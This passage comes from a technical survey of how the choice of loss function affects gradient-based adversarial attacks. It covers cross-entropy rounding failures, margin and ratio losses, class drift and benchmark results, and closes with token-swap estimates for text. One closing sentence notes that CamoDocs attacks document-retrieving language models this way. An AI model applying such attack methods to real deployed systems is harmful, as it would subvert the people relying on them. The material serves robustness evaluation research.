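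The probabilities of the wrong classes stay above 0 at larger logit gaps, because single precision can represent very small numbers much more finely than differences from 1. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu calculate that these probabilities also become 0 when the gap between the two largest logits reaches 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision. For gaps between about 17 and 103 in single precision, software that computes each factor separately can therefore return a gradient that still raises the wrong classes' logits but no longer lowers the true label's. At larger gaps, the whole gradient and its sign are 0, so no pixel changes.

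The complement loss avoids this problem because its factor $p_y$ is close to 1 when the model is confidently right. The software has to compute this loss as the log-sum-exp of all the logits minus the log-sum-exp of the wrong ones, because computing $1 - p_y$ first would mean taking the logarithm of 0 when $p_y$ rounds to 1.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so it changes neither the network's predictions nor its true robustness. Croce and Hein divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and for each divisor ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images with ε = 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was 0 and the attack achieved almost nothing. Rescaling the logits alone made the measurement of robustness much more accurate.

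In their main tests, which used the original logits, the network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced this to 79.67%, and the full AutoAttack package reduced it to 40.22%. Yu and Xu later plotted the gap between the network's two largest logits and found values in the thousands, far beyond the limit for single precision. Dividing the logits by 1,000 would reduce a gap of 10,000 to 10.

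A designer who wanted to look good in such a test could multiply the logits by a large constant. Training can also inflate the gaps between logits by accident, because it can make the weights larger, especially without regularisation, which penalises large weights. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) studied undefended networks in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*. On a small network trained without regularisation, many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 0.00000001.

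They tried two remedies, dividing the logits by a constant and attacking a wrong class instead. The best choice was a targeted attack on the second most likely class. Its factor $1 - p_t$ is close to 1 when the model is confidently right, so it doesn't round to 0. They applied this attack to the images on which the ordinary one had failed, with ε = 4/255. Some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent, were:

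| Data | Network | FGSM | FGSM, then second class | PGD | PGD, then second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small, with batch normalisation | 28.66 | 9.93 | 6.26 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, 28 layers | 21.90 | 11.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | WideResNet, 28 layers | 49.74 | 45.46 | 4.06 | 3.73 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet, 50 layers | 19.78 | 3.36 | 2.02 | 0.40 |

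The comparison is fairer for PGD than for FGSM. Lee and Chandrakasan gave ordinary PGD extra random starts, so both versions had the same number of attempts. FGSM has no random start, so part of its improvement may come from a second try in a new direction. The effect of regularisation supports their explanation. On another small CIFAR-10 network, the remedy lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 percentage points without regularisation and by 4.48 points with it.

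### Rescaling also changes the direction

With two classes, $m$ is just the difference between the logits. Dividing the logits by 10 divides $m$ by 10, which leaves the sign step unchanged except for rounding. With more classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class counts. The gradient of the soft margin is

$$\nabla_x m = \nabla_x z_y - \sum_{i \neq y} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y}\, \nabla_x z_i$$

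and the weights $p_i/(1 - p_y)$ add up to 1. For the cat photograph they are 0.731 for "dog" and 0.269 for "fox". Dividing the logits by 10 makes the wrong classes nearly equal, with weights of 0.525 and 0.475. Multiplying the logits by 10 instead would give "dog" a weight of 0.99995.

Dividing the logits by 10 can reverse a step. Suppose the four-pixel classifier had a fifth pixel with weights of 0 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −2 for "fox", and constants that keep the clean logits the same. With the original logits, brightening this pixel raises the loss, because 0.731 × 1 − 0.269 × 2 is 0.19, which is positive. After the division, the sum is 0.525 × 1 − 0.475 × 2, or −0.43, so the attack darkens the pixel. The loss on rescaled logits is therefore not, in general, an increasing function of the original loss, and a better result after rescaling doesn't prove that rounding was the problem.

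This complicates the work of Yu and Xu, who blame floating-point errors for much of the failure of cross-entropy attacks. To fix these errors, they divide the logits at every step by the current gap between the two largest, so that the gap in the rescaled logits is always 1. They treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. In a test with 100 iterations, this cut the measured accuracy of the Atzmon network from 79.12% to 40.06%, as one would expect if its gradients had been rounding to 0.

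Their method also found more errors in all 18 of the other CIFAR-10 networks that they attacked with a limit per pixel, an improvement of 0.86 to 7.58 percentage points. Yu and Xu attribute this to smaller rounding errors. They believe that rounding errors grow as an image approaches the boundary between two classes. On a network trained with TRADES, they tracked images that the network still classified correctly after an attack with the ordinary loss. With that loss, the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label quickly fell almost to 0 and then stayed slightly positive. With the rescaled loss, the lead kept falling below 0.

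Another of their experiments casts doubt on rounding as an explanation for the TRADES network. They repeated the attack in half, single and double precision, and ordinary PGD gave almost the same robust accuracy each time. Moving from single to double precision reduces rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million, so if those errors had stopped the attack at the boundary, double precision should have fixed the problem.

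The changed weights among the wrong classes are a more likely cause. Close to the boundary the gap is small, so dividing the logits by it enlarges them and concentrates the attack on the closest wrong class. The largest of the 18 improvements was on a network whose gaps were all below 1. With gaps that small, vanishing gradients cannot be the problem, but rescaling sharpens the weights considerably. Yu and Xu found that the number of classes contributing to the gradient affects the attack's strength.

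To give the method a firmer theoretical basis, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks with CE Loss*, derive upper bounds on the relative error for untargeted and targeted attacks, before and after success. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the bound is lowest when $c(1 - p_y)$ is highest, where $c$ is the factor that multiplies the logits and $p_y$ is computed from the rescaled logits. With two classes, this happens when the rescaled gap is about 1.28, close to the value of 1 that Yu and Xu had chosen by experiment. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so the new method recalculates it before every step.

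The new method gained at most 0.2 percentage points over the 2023 method on the CIFAR-10 networks with a limit per pixel, and was slightly worse on both ImageNet networks. The bound covers only the part of the gradient that separates the two largest logits. Yu and colleagues' formula for the whole gradient also contains the differences between lower-ranked logits, whose relative weights change with $c$. Their experiments therefore change both the direction of the attack and its rounding error, and can't separate the two effects.

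### When distance is part of the objective

So far the attacker has had a fixed limit ε. Some attacks look for the smallest change that works instead, and subtract a penalty for distance from the loss. Tramèr and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) - \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

where λ sets the price of distance. Carlini and Wagner write a minimisation of distance plus $c$ times an objective $f$. With $f = -L$ and λ = 1/$c$, the two are the same problem. The penalty has to change sign along with the loss, or the attacker ends up rewarding distance.

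The length of the gradient now matters, because the search moves only if the loss rises faster than the penalty. Suppose there are two classes, an image starts at $m = 10$, and every unit of distance lowers $m$ by 1, so the label changes after 10 units. No value of λ makes the search stop there. At the start, the cross-entropy loss rises by only 0.00005 per unit. If λ is larger than this, the search stays at the clean image. If λ is smaller, the search moves away from the clean image, and the loss rises faster as it goes, by 0.5 per unit at the boundary and nearly 1 beyond it. The search therefore continues past the boundary until it reaches the limits of the permitted pixel values.

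The complement loss works much better here. It falls by $p_y$ per unit of distance, which is nearly 1 at the start, 0.5 at the boundary and close to 0 well beyond it. With λ = 0.5 the search stops exactly at the boundary, and a slightly lower λ takes it just across.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives in experiments that used only targeted attacks. For each of 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, they tried 20 values of $c$, running 10,000 iterations of Adam for each, to find the value that gave the smallest successful change. They also compared three ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1. The results below are for a change of variables, which writes each pixel value as a function that cannot leave this range, and for targets chosen at random from the wrong classes. Distortion is the Euclidean length of the change, averaged over successful attacks only.

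| Objective to minimise | Distortion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Largest other probability minus $p_t$, cut off at 0 | 3.22 | 44% |
| The same difference of probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| 0.5 − $p_t$, cut off at 0 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Minus the logarithm of a multiple of $p_t$ | 3.58 | 100% |
| Largest other logit minus $z_t$, cut off at 0 | 3.47 | 100% |
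| The same difference of logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

Among the objectives that always succeeded, cross-entropy needed the largest changes and the logit margin needed the smallest. The value of 3.22 is no better than 3.47, because it excludes the 56% of digits on which the attack failed.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor result for cross-entropy to its gradient. They measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$, about one millionth, around the clean image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when it makes the loss outweigh the distance penalty.

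The explanation fits the untargeted loss, since $1 - p_y$ is one millionth at about $m = 14$. But it doesn't fit targeted cross-entropy, whose factor $1 - p_t$ is close to 1 at the start of an attack. A tiny initial gradient would make sense for an objective based on $p_t$ itself, without the logarithm. The printed formulas don't resolve this mismatch. The cross-entropy formula has a minus sign that would drive the target's probability down, and the fifth objective takes the logarithm of $2p_t - 2$, which is never positive. If Carlini and Wagner meant $-\log(2p_t)$, this objective differs from targeted cross-entropy only by a constant, so the two should have produced the same distortion instead of 3.58 and 4.35.

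The experiment is good evidence that the form of the objective matters once there is a penalty, and that a difference of logits is a good choice. It is weaker evidence against targeted cross-entropy, and it did not test the untargeted loss.

### When many inputs share one perturbation

Attackers often process images in batches and add up the losses. This is harmless when every image has its own perturbation, because the gradient for one image's pixels depends only on that image's loss. It becomes a problem when the inputs share something, such as a universal perturbation added to every image, the parameters of Mao and colleagues' network, or, in some attacks on text, a trigger phrase meant to work in many texts.

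In these cases, the attacker follows the gradient of a sum:

$$\nabla_\delta \sum_n L_n = -\sum_n (1 - p_y^{(n)})\, \nabla_\delta m_n$$

Here δ is the shared perturbation and $n$ indexes the inputs. Each input is weighted in proportion to $1 - p_y$, so the inputs that the model already gets badly wrong have the most weight. Suppose one image is at $m = -10$ and nine others are at $m = 2$. The misclassified image has a weight of 1.00, and the nine that the attacker still needs to fool have a combined weight of 1.07. If those nine were at $m = 10$, the misclassified image would have more than 2,000 times their combined weight.

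The highest total loss may not even belong to the perturbation with the most errors. Take two images in a two-class problem, both at $m = 1$. One pattern moves them to −10 and 3, and another moves both to −1. The first produces one error and the second produces two:

| Pattern | Soft margins | Errors | Total cross-entropy | Total with each loss capped at 2 | Total complement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
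| First | −10 and 3 | 1 | 10.05 | 2.05 | 3.05 |
| Second | −1 and −1 | 2 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0.63 |

Maximising the total cross-entropy selects the first pattern because one extreme error adds more to the total than two mild ones. Minimising the negated total selects the same pattern. Capping each image's loss selects the second pattern instead, because once an image reaches the cap, making its error more extreme adds nothing to the total and its gradient no longer contributes. The attacker has to set the cap high enough that images don't reach it while the model still classifies them correctly. Minimising the total complement loss also selects the second pattern, without a cap.

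In image segmentation, a network labels each pixel separately, for example as road or pedestrian, and an attacker adds up the losses of all the pixels. The same imbalance can then arise within one image, with pixels that are already misclassified dominating the gradient. The attacker can counter this by giving those pixels less weight in the sum, so that more of the gradient comes from pixels the network still labels correctly. But if the misclassified pixels get zero weight, nothing in the loss prevents them from changing back to the right label as the attack continues.

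## When a high loss is not a wrong answer

Even an attack on a single image can reach a high loss without causing an error. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true label, but the model is wrong only if another class has a higher probability. With two classes, this happens whenever the true label's probability falls below one half. With more classes, the true label can have a low probability and still be the most probable, because the rest is spread over many wrong classes.

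### Two thresholds

If the model misclassifies an input, some wrong class has a probability at least as high as $p_y$. These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so $p_y$ is at most one half and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69.

If the model classifies an input correctly, $p_y$ is the largest of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1. It is therefore at least $1/K$, and the loss is at most log $K$. This gives two rules:

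$$L < \log 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{right answer}, \qquad L > \log K \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wrong answer}$$

Between the two thresholds, where $p_y$ is between $1/K$ and one half, the answer can be right or wrong at any value of the loss. If the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, each gets less than $p_y$ and the answer is right. If it gives all the remaining probability to one wrong class, that class gets more than half and the answer is wrong.

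| Number of classes | Always right below | Always wrong above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

For two classes the band is empty. For 1,000 classes it covers every $p_y$ from 0.1% to 50%.

The same band appears in the logits. The hard margin $M$ is the true label's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the input. The soft margin $m$, which determines the cross-entropy loss, subtracts the log-sum-exp of all the other logits instead. That quantity exceeds the largest of them by at most $\log(K-1)$, so

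$$M - \log(K-1) \;\le\; m \;\le\; M$$

An attacker can lower both $m$ and $M$ by raising the score of the leading wrong class. Raising the scores of many weak classes together also lowers $m$, but may leave $M$ unchanged.

Maximising cross-entropy can lead an attacker to choose an image that the model classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. Suppose the attacker can choose between two perturbed images, A and B, and the model has ten classes. At A, the true label has a probability of 0.20 and each of the nine wrong classes has 0.089, so the answer is right even though the loss is 1.61. At B, the true label has 0.45, one wrong class has 0.50, and the other eight share the remaining 0.05, so the answer is wrong with a loss of only 0.80.

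The attacker can partly avoid this problem by checking the predicted label after every step and keeping any image that the model gets wrong. A search that passes through B on its way to A then succeeds, but it would discard B if it returned only the image with the highest loss. Checking labels doesn't help if the search never comes near B. The gradient at A is a poor guide because it gives all nine wrong classes the same weight.

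### Raising an upper bound

Robey and colleagues trace the problem to the reason for using cross-entropy in training. The loss is an upper bound on the 0-or-1 error:

$$\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k z_k(x) \neq y\right] \;\le\; L(x, y)$$

The average loss gives an upper bound on a model's error rate, so training that lowers the loss also lowers this bound. An attacker who raises the loss is only guaranteed to raise the bound, and the error rate can stay at 0. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the error while the trainer minimises an upper bound. The game would then no longer be zero-sum, because the two would have different objectives.

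The bound fails with natural logarithms, because image B has an error of 1 but a loss of 0.80. It holds with base-2 logarithms, because every misclassified input has $p_y$ of at most one half and therefore a loss of at least 1. Changing the base only divides the loss by 0.69, so the same image maximises it and the argument still holds.

With a fixed number of classes $K$, any cross-entropy loss above log $K$ means a wrong answer. Robey and colleagues' further claim, that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the error is 0, is therefore too strong for fixed $K$. In their illustration, the loss grows without limit only because the number of classes does. If the highest loss in the perturbation set is above log $K$, the image with that loss is an adversarial example. A perfect maximiser of cross-entropy can miss an existing adversarial example only if the highest loss lies inside the band.

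The loss on undefended networks is often well above the threshold, which is 2.30 for ten digits. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was so confident in its wrong answers that it gave the true label a probability of at most 2.4% on average, so its average loss on the images it misclassified was at least 3.7.

Defended networks tend to give less extreme probabilities. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues examined 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) and found an average confidence of about 0.67 for 15 of them, even without an attack. These networks are more likely to stay within the band, and they are also the ones whose robustness people most want to measure.

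### A linear counterexample

The ten-class example assumed that both images were available, but Robey and colleagues constructed a classifier for which maximising cross-entropy does miss an adversarial example. The classifier has two inputs and three classes, with logits $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The clean input is $(0, -1)$, its true label is class 1, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

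| Input | Logits | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | Class 1, right |
| Highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Class 1, right |
| Smallest hard margin, (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Class 3, wrong |

Raising $x_2$ lowers the true label's logit. Raising $x_1$ raises class 3's logit and lowers class 2's by the same amount, so near $x_1 = 0$ the two effects on the loss nearly cancel. An attacker maximising cross-entropy therefore uses the whole distance on $x_2$, and the model still narrowly predicts the true label. An attacker minimising the hard margin can let class 2's logit fall, and splits the distance evenly between the two inputs, which is enough to give class 3 the highest logit.

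Better optimisation or more restarts wouldn't help here. The loss has only one local maximum in the permitted disc, so a search from any starting point should end at $(0, -0.2)$. The losses in the last two rows both lie between log 2 (0.69) and log 3 (1.10), as the thresholds require.

### Losses that change sign at an error

The hard-margin loss is $-M$, or

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss, $\left(\max_{i \neq y} z_i\right) - z_y$, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the logit of the correct class $y$, so it is positive exactly when the model answers wrongly. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$ for the leading wrong class $i$, with no weight on the other classes. Carlini and Wagner's best objective was a targeted version of this loss.

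Robey and colleagues prove that an attacker who finds the permitted image with the highest hard-margin loss has solved the original problem of finding an adversarial example if one exists. If the model misclassifies any permitted image, the loss on that image is positive, so the maximum is positive too. If the maximum is negative, the true label has the highest logit on every permitted image and no adversarial example exists. If the maximum is exactly zero, two logits tie, and the answer depends on how the software breaks ties. The proof covers any classifier, but it applies only to the true maximum, which a gradient search on a deep network may not find.

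Their attack runs a separate search for each wrong class $j$, raising $z_j - z_y$, and keeps the best result. This takes nine searches on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 on ImageNet. On nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, with 30 steps per search, it gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. This is little evidence for the margin itself, because Auto-PGD with 30 steps and another targeted loss did equally well or slightly better on all nine networks. The result may be due to trying several targets.

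Robey and colleagues also trained networks on images found by their margin attack. Networks trained on PGD images often reach their best robust accuracy partway through training and then get worse. When tested with a 40-step PGD attack, such a network fell from 45.91% at its best to 39.45% at the end of training, while one trained with the margin attack fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%. The margin attack reduced the late decline but did not improve the best robust accuracy, and it took more computation.

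Croce and Hein divide the hard margin by another difference between logits. If $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits in order, their difference-of-logits-ratio loss is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator, $M$, determines the sign of the loss. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits, so large logits can't weaken the attack as they do with cross-entropy.

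While the answer is right, $z_{(1)}$ is the true label's logit and the loss lies between −1 and 0. For the cat photograph, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, it is −0.5. The loss rises if "dog" moves up towards "cat" or if "fox" moves down. Cross-entropy instead rises when "fox" moves up, and the hard margin is unaffected by either change to "fox". Because of the denominator, the loss is higher for images on which one wrong class is close to the true label and the rest are far behind. After the answer has changed, raising the loss lowers the true label's logit further relative to the others.

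The ratio loss needs at least three classes, so it is undefined for two-class tasks, which are common in text. The targeted version replaces the numerator with $z_y - z_t$ and $z_{(3)}$ with the average of the third and fourth logits. Without the second change, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the target ranked third, and the loss would stay at −1.

The probability-margin loss works with probabilities instead of logits. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, define it as $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is

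$$p_y \, \nabla_x(-\log p_y) \;+\; p_{\max}\, \nabla_x \log p_{\max}$$

The first term raises the cross-entropy loss, and the second lowers the targeted loss on the leading wrong class. The hard-margin loss adds the same two parts with equal weights, because $-\log p_y + \log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - z_y$. For the cat photograph, the weights in the probability margin are 0.665 and 0.245, so the attack starts closer to a cross-entropy attack. At the decision boundary, $p_y$ equals $p_{\max}$, so a sign step is the same as for the hard margin.

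All three alternatives rank images A and B correctly:

| Loss | Image A (right answer) | Image B (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Hard margin | −0.81 | 0.11 |
| Ratio | −1.00 | 0.02 |
| Probability margin | −0.11 | 0.05 |

When the model is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of the probability margin nearly vanishes because both probabilities barely change. Attacks that used differences of probabilities often failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests on an undefended network. Xie and colleagues tested defended networks, where this is less of a problem.

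### Class drift

Lowering $p_y$ shifts probability to the other classes, and the cross-entropy is the same whichever of them receives it. The attack may raise the probability of one wrong class for a while, then another, without any of them overtaking the true label. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this class drift and study it in black-box attacks, where each step uses a query to the model.

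A gradient step is partly protected against drift because it gives the most weight to the wrong class with the highest probability. Attacks that try random changes lack this protection. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, then recolours randomly placed squares, making them smaller as the search goes on. It keeps a change only if the loss improves, and it stops at the first wrong label. With cross-entropy, it keeps any square that lowers $p_y$, including one that moves the probability to a class with no real chance of overtaking the true label. By default it uses the hard margin, so it keeps a square only if the true label's lead shrinks.

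Tariolle and Yger compared the two losses on ResNet-50, an undefended ImageNet classifier, allowing 15,000 queries per image. They also tried a simple remedy for cross-entropy, running the untargeted attack briefly and then fixing the leading wrong class as the target.

| Loss in Square Attack | Success rate | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| Cross-entropy, then a fixed target | 98.0% | 1,791 |
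| Hard margin | 98.7% | 1,453 |
| Hard margin, then a fixed target | 98.7% | 1,583 |

Fixing a target closed nearly the whole gap, but added nothing to an attack that already used the margin. This is good evidence that cross-entropy had failed because it had no definite competing class. The choice of target also matters. With 10,000 queries, ordinary cross-entropy succeeded on 81% of images, but targeting a random wrong class reduced this to 53%. Targeting the class that came second on the clean image worked almost as well as waiting to see which class the attack moved towards.

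SimBA, another black-box attack, changes one frequency component of the image at a time and keeps changes that lower $p_y$. Its success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 43% to 70% with a fixed target. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, did not improve. Its success rate on one network fell from 49% to 41%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Tariolle and Yger attribute the lack of improvement to the direction that an estimated gradient already provides. Their explanation is consistent with the weights in the cross-entropy gradient.

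Drift does not always hurt an attack. On four of the five undefended networks in the study, Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on all 100 images without a target. Choosing a target also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, even when Tariolle and Yger used as the target the class that an earlier untargeted run had ended up in. For most images on the larger of these two networks, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or never succeeded, so a better direction could help in few cases. These tests used only 50 images, so each image counted for two percentage points, and smaller effects would have been hard to detect. All the experiments used 1,000 classes, and Tariolle and Yger expect less drift with fewer.

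### How much the loss matters for gradient attacks

Croce and Hein repeated their test of Auto-PGD on 43 defended networks with two other losses. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the hard margin and 48.53% with the ratio loss. Changing the loss had a larger effect than improving the optimiser. Replacing the best fixed-step version of PGD with Auto-PGD lowered the average by only 1.0 point with the hard margin and 1.9 points with the ratio loss.

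A few unusual networks can dominate such averages. Schwinn and colleagues published results for each of their 19 CIFAR-10 networks. On average, the ratio loss gave a robust accuracy 3.6 points lower than cross-entropy did, but leaving out two networks reduces the difference to 1.1 points. Cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses on four networks, by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

One of the two unusual networks has very large logits, so its gradients can round to zero. The other, by Jin and Rinard, has logits close to zero, and the attack reduced its accuracy to 52.33% with cross-entropy, 47.78% with the hard margin and 21.33% with the ratio loss. Cross-entropy may be the weakest here because tiny differences between logits make all the wrong classes almost equally probable, so the attack pushes them all up together. This is more likely than Schwinn and colleagues' suggestion that cross-entropy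 changes too little from step to step, because a sign step has the same length however flat the loss is. When they scaled the logits to a fixed range and kept cross-entropy, accuracy fell to 18.29%, lower than with the ratio loss.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), tested a more uniform group of networks, which share a training method and, in the results below, an architecture. Each attack ran for 100 steps, which the targeted attack repeated for each of several wrong classes. In the first four rows, each pixel can change by at most 8/255. In the last, the Euclidean length of the change is at most 128/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

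| Data | Classes | Clean | Cross-entropy | Ratio | Targeted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.44 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.29 |
| SVHN | 10 | 95.56 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72.58 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.81 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 65.19 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit | 10 | 95.16 | 84.45 | 83.86 | 83.63 |

With a limit per pixel, the cross-entropy attack overstated robust accuracy relative to the targeted attack by 3.0 and 4.3 points on the two ten-class datasets, 5.3 points with 100 classes, and 6.2 points with 200. If the band between log 2 and log $K$ matters, we would expect the gap to grow with the number of classes, $K$, as it does here, but four datasets can't establish this.

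The ratio loss adds almost no running time. On CIFAR-100, the attack took about 213 seconds with cross-entropy and 216 with the ratio loss. The targeted attack took 1,241 seconds and lowered the measured accuracy by another 0.8 points.

With a Euclidean limit, the gap between cross-entropy and the targeted attack was only 0.8 points. Croce and Hein likewise call the differences between losses marginal in this setting. The gap was small partly because there were fewer errors to find. The targeted attack lowered accuracy by 11.5 points with the Euclidean limit and by 25.2 points with the per-pixel limit. Cross-entropy missed about 7% of the reduction with the Euclidean limit and 12% with the per-pixel limit, so it still did better with the Euclidean limit, but by less than the raw gaps suggest. A Euclidean limit alone doesn't prevent cross-entropy from failing, since the linear counterexample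 also uses Euclidean distance.

### Where cross-entropy still helps

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also combined the two losses. Auto-PGD computes one gradient before its main loop begins, and they used one loss for this initial gradient and the other for the rest of the attack. Starting with cross-entropy and continuing with the ratio loss beat the ratio loss alone on all 12 networks they tested. On the CIFAR-100 network from the table, the four combinations gave these robust accuracies:

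| Loss for the start | Main loss: cross-entropy | Main loss: ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.06% | 39.00% |
| Ratio | 43.01% | 39.59% |

The best combination came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack in about a sixth of the time. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that it is better to start with cross-entropy and continue with the ratio loss.

The right-hand column supports the first half of this conclusion, but the left-hand column is evidence against it. When cross-entropy is the main loss, starting with the ratio loss works better, as it did on all eight networks with both results reported. Switching losses after the start seems to help in either order. The advantage of using the ratio loss in the main loop is much clearer, at about 3 to 5 points on this network whichever loss comes first.

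Xie and colleagues found another exception to the ranking of the losses. They ran Auto-PGD on 29 of the most robust publicly listed networks, with limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On all 18 CIFAR networks, cross-entropy was weaker than both the ratio loss and the hard margin. On the 11 ImageNet networks, it found more errors than the ratio loss on seven and more than the hard margin on six. Three of the ImageNet results show how much the ranking varies:

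| ImageNet network | Cross-entropy | Ratio | Hard margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.25% | 59.69% | 59.63% | 57.85% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.04% | 56.78% | 56.19% | 54.74% |
| "Mixing", a combination of classifiers | 67.24% | 60.94% | 59.56% | 59.18% |

Cross-entropy need not do worst on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has the widest band of any dataset here, because the thresholds only mark where cross-entropy can fail. They don't show how often a real network has an image like A in its perturbation set, or whether an attack with another loss would find the image like B. Xie and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy spreads an attack over several wrong classes but makes it hard to focus on one, while the hard margin focuses on one but explores too little. With 1,000 classes, the wrong class that scores highest on the clean image may not be the easiest to reach.

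The probability margin, which combines the two approaches, found the most errors on all 29 networks. Its advantage over the best of the other three losses was small on CIFAR-10 and averaged about 1.2 points on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues then built it into a two-stage attack. The first stage either raises $p_{\max}$ or lowers $p_y$, and the second uses the full margin. Lowering $p_y$ takes the same sign steps as raising cross-entropy, so maximising cross-entropy remains one way to choose a starting point. The attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 3% of AutoAttack's time.

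An untargeted attack can also focus too early on one wrong class. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked defended CIFAR-10 networks using Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, most errors fell into a few pairs of classes. The networks classified about 60% of the misclassified cars as trucks and a third of the misclassified cats as dogs. The researchers argue that an untargeted attack often moves towards an obvious wrong class and misses another it could have reached. Their loss adds random noise to the logits at each step so that the search tries more directions. Combined with logit rescaling, it found more errors than any of the three older losses on all 19 networks.

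This is consistent with the evidence on class drift, because the two groups studied different attacks. Tariolle and Yger's random search had no definite competing class among the 1,000, whereas the gradient attack of Schwinn and colleagues had one and often kept the same one. Repeating a targeted attack over several classes avoids both problems, because each run targets one class and together the runs cover many. It remains the most reliable choice when the tester has the resources to run it.

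## Following a gradient when the input is made of tokens

An attacker on images can handle a curved loss by taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. A text attacker can also compute a gradient, but can't take a step smaller than replacing one token with another.

### The swap estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank such replacements. Suppose a text contains the token $a$, with embedding $e_a$, and backpropagation gives the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to that embedding. If the gradient stayed the same all the way from $e_a$ to $e_b$, replacing $a$ with $b$ would change the loss by

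$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. This is the linear estimate behind the fast gradient sign method, with $\delta = e_b - e_a$. A text attacker has only one possible δ for each other token in the vocabulary.

Ebrahimi and colleagues derive the estimate from one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Replacing $a$ with $b$ subtracts 1 from the entry for $a$ and adds 1 to the entry for $b$, so the estimated change is the derivative for $b$ minus the derivative for $a$. The embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so by the chain rule these derivatives are $e_b \cdot g$ and $e_a \cdot g$, and the two versions agree.

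The estimate takes little compute. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and multiplying those gradients by the embedding table gives an estimated score for every possible single-token swap. Exact scores would take a separate forward pass for each swap, and a text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 has 599,980 of them.

*CamoDocs* (2026), which attacks language models that look up documents before they answer, still uses this method because exact scoring needs one forward pass per vocabulary token at every iteration. At a single position, $e_a \cdot g$ is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank tokens by $e_b \cdot g$ alone. Comparing swaps at different positions requires the full difference. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) computes this difference to choose the position and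 the token together.

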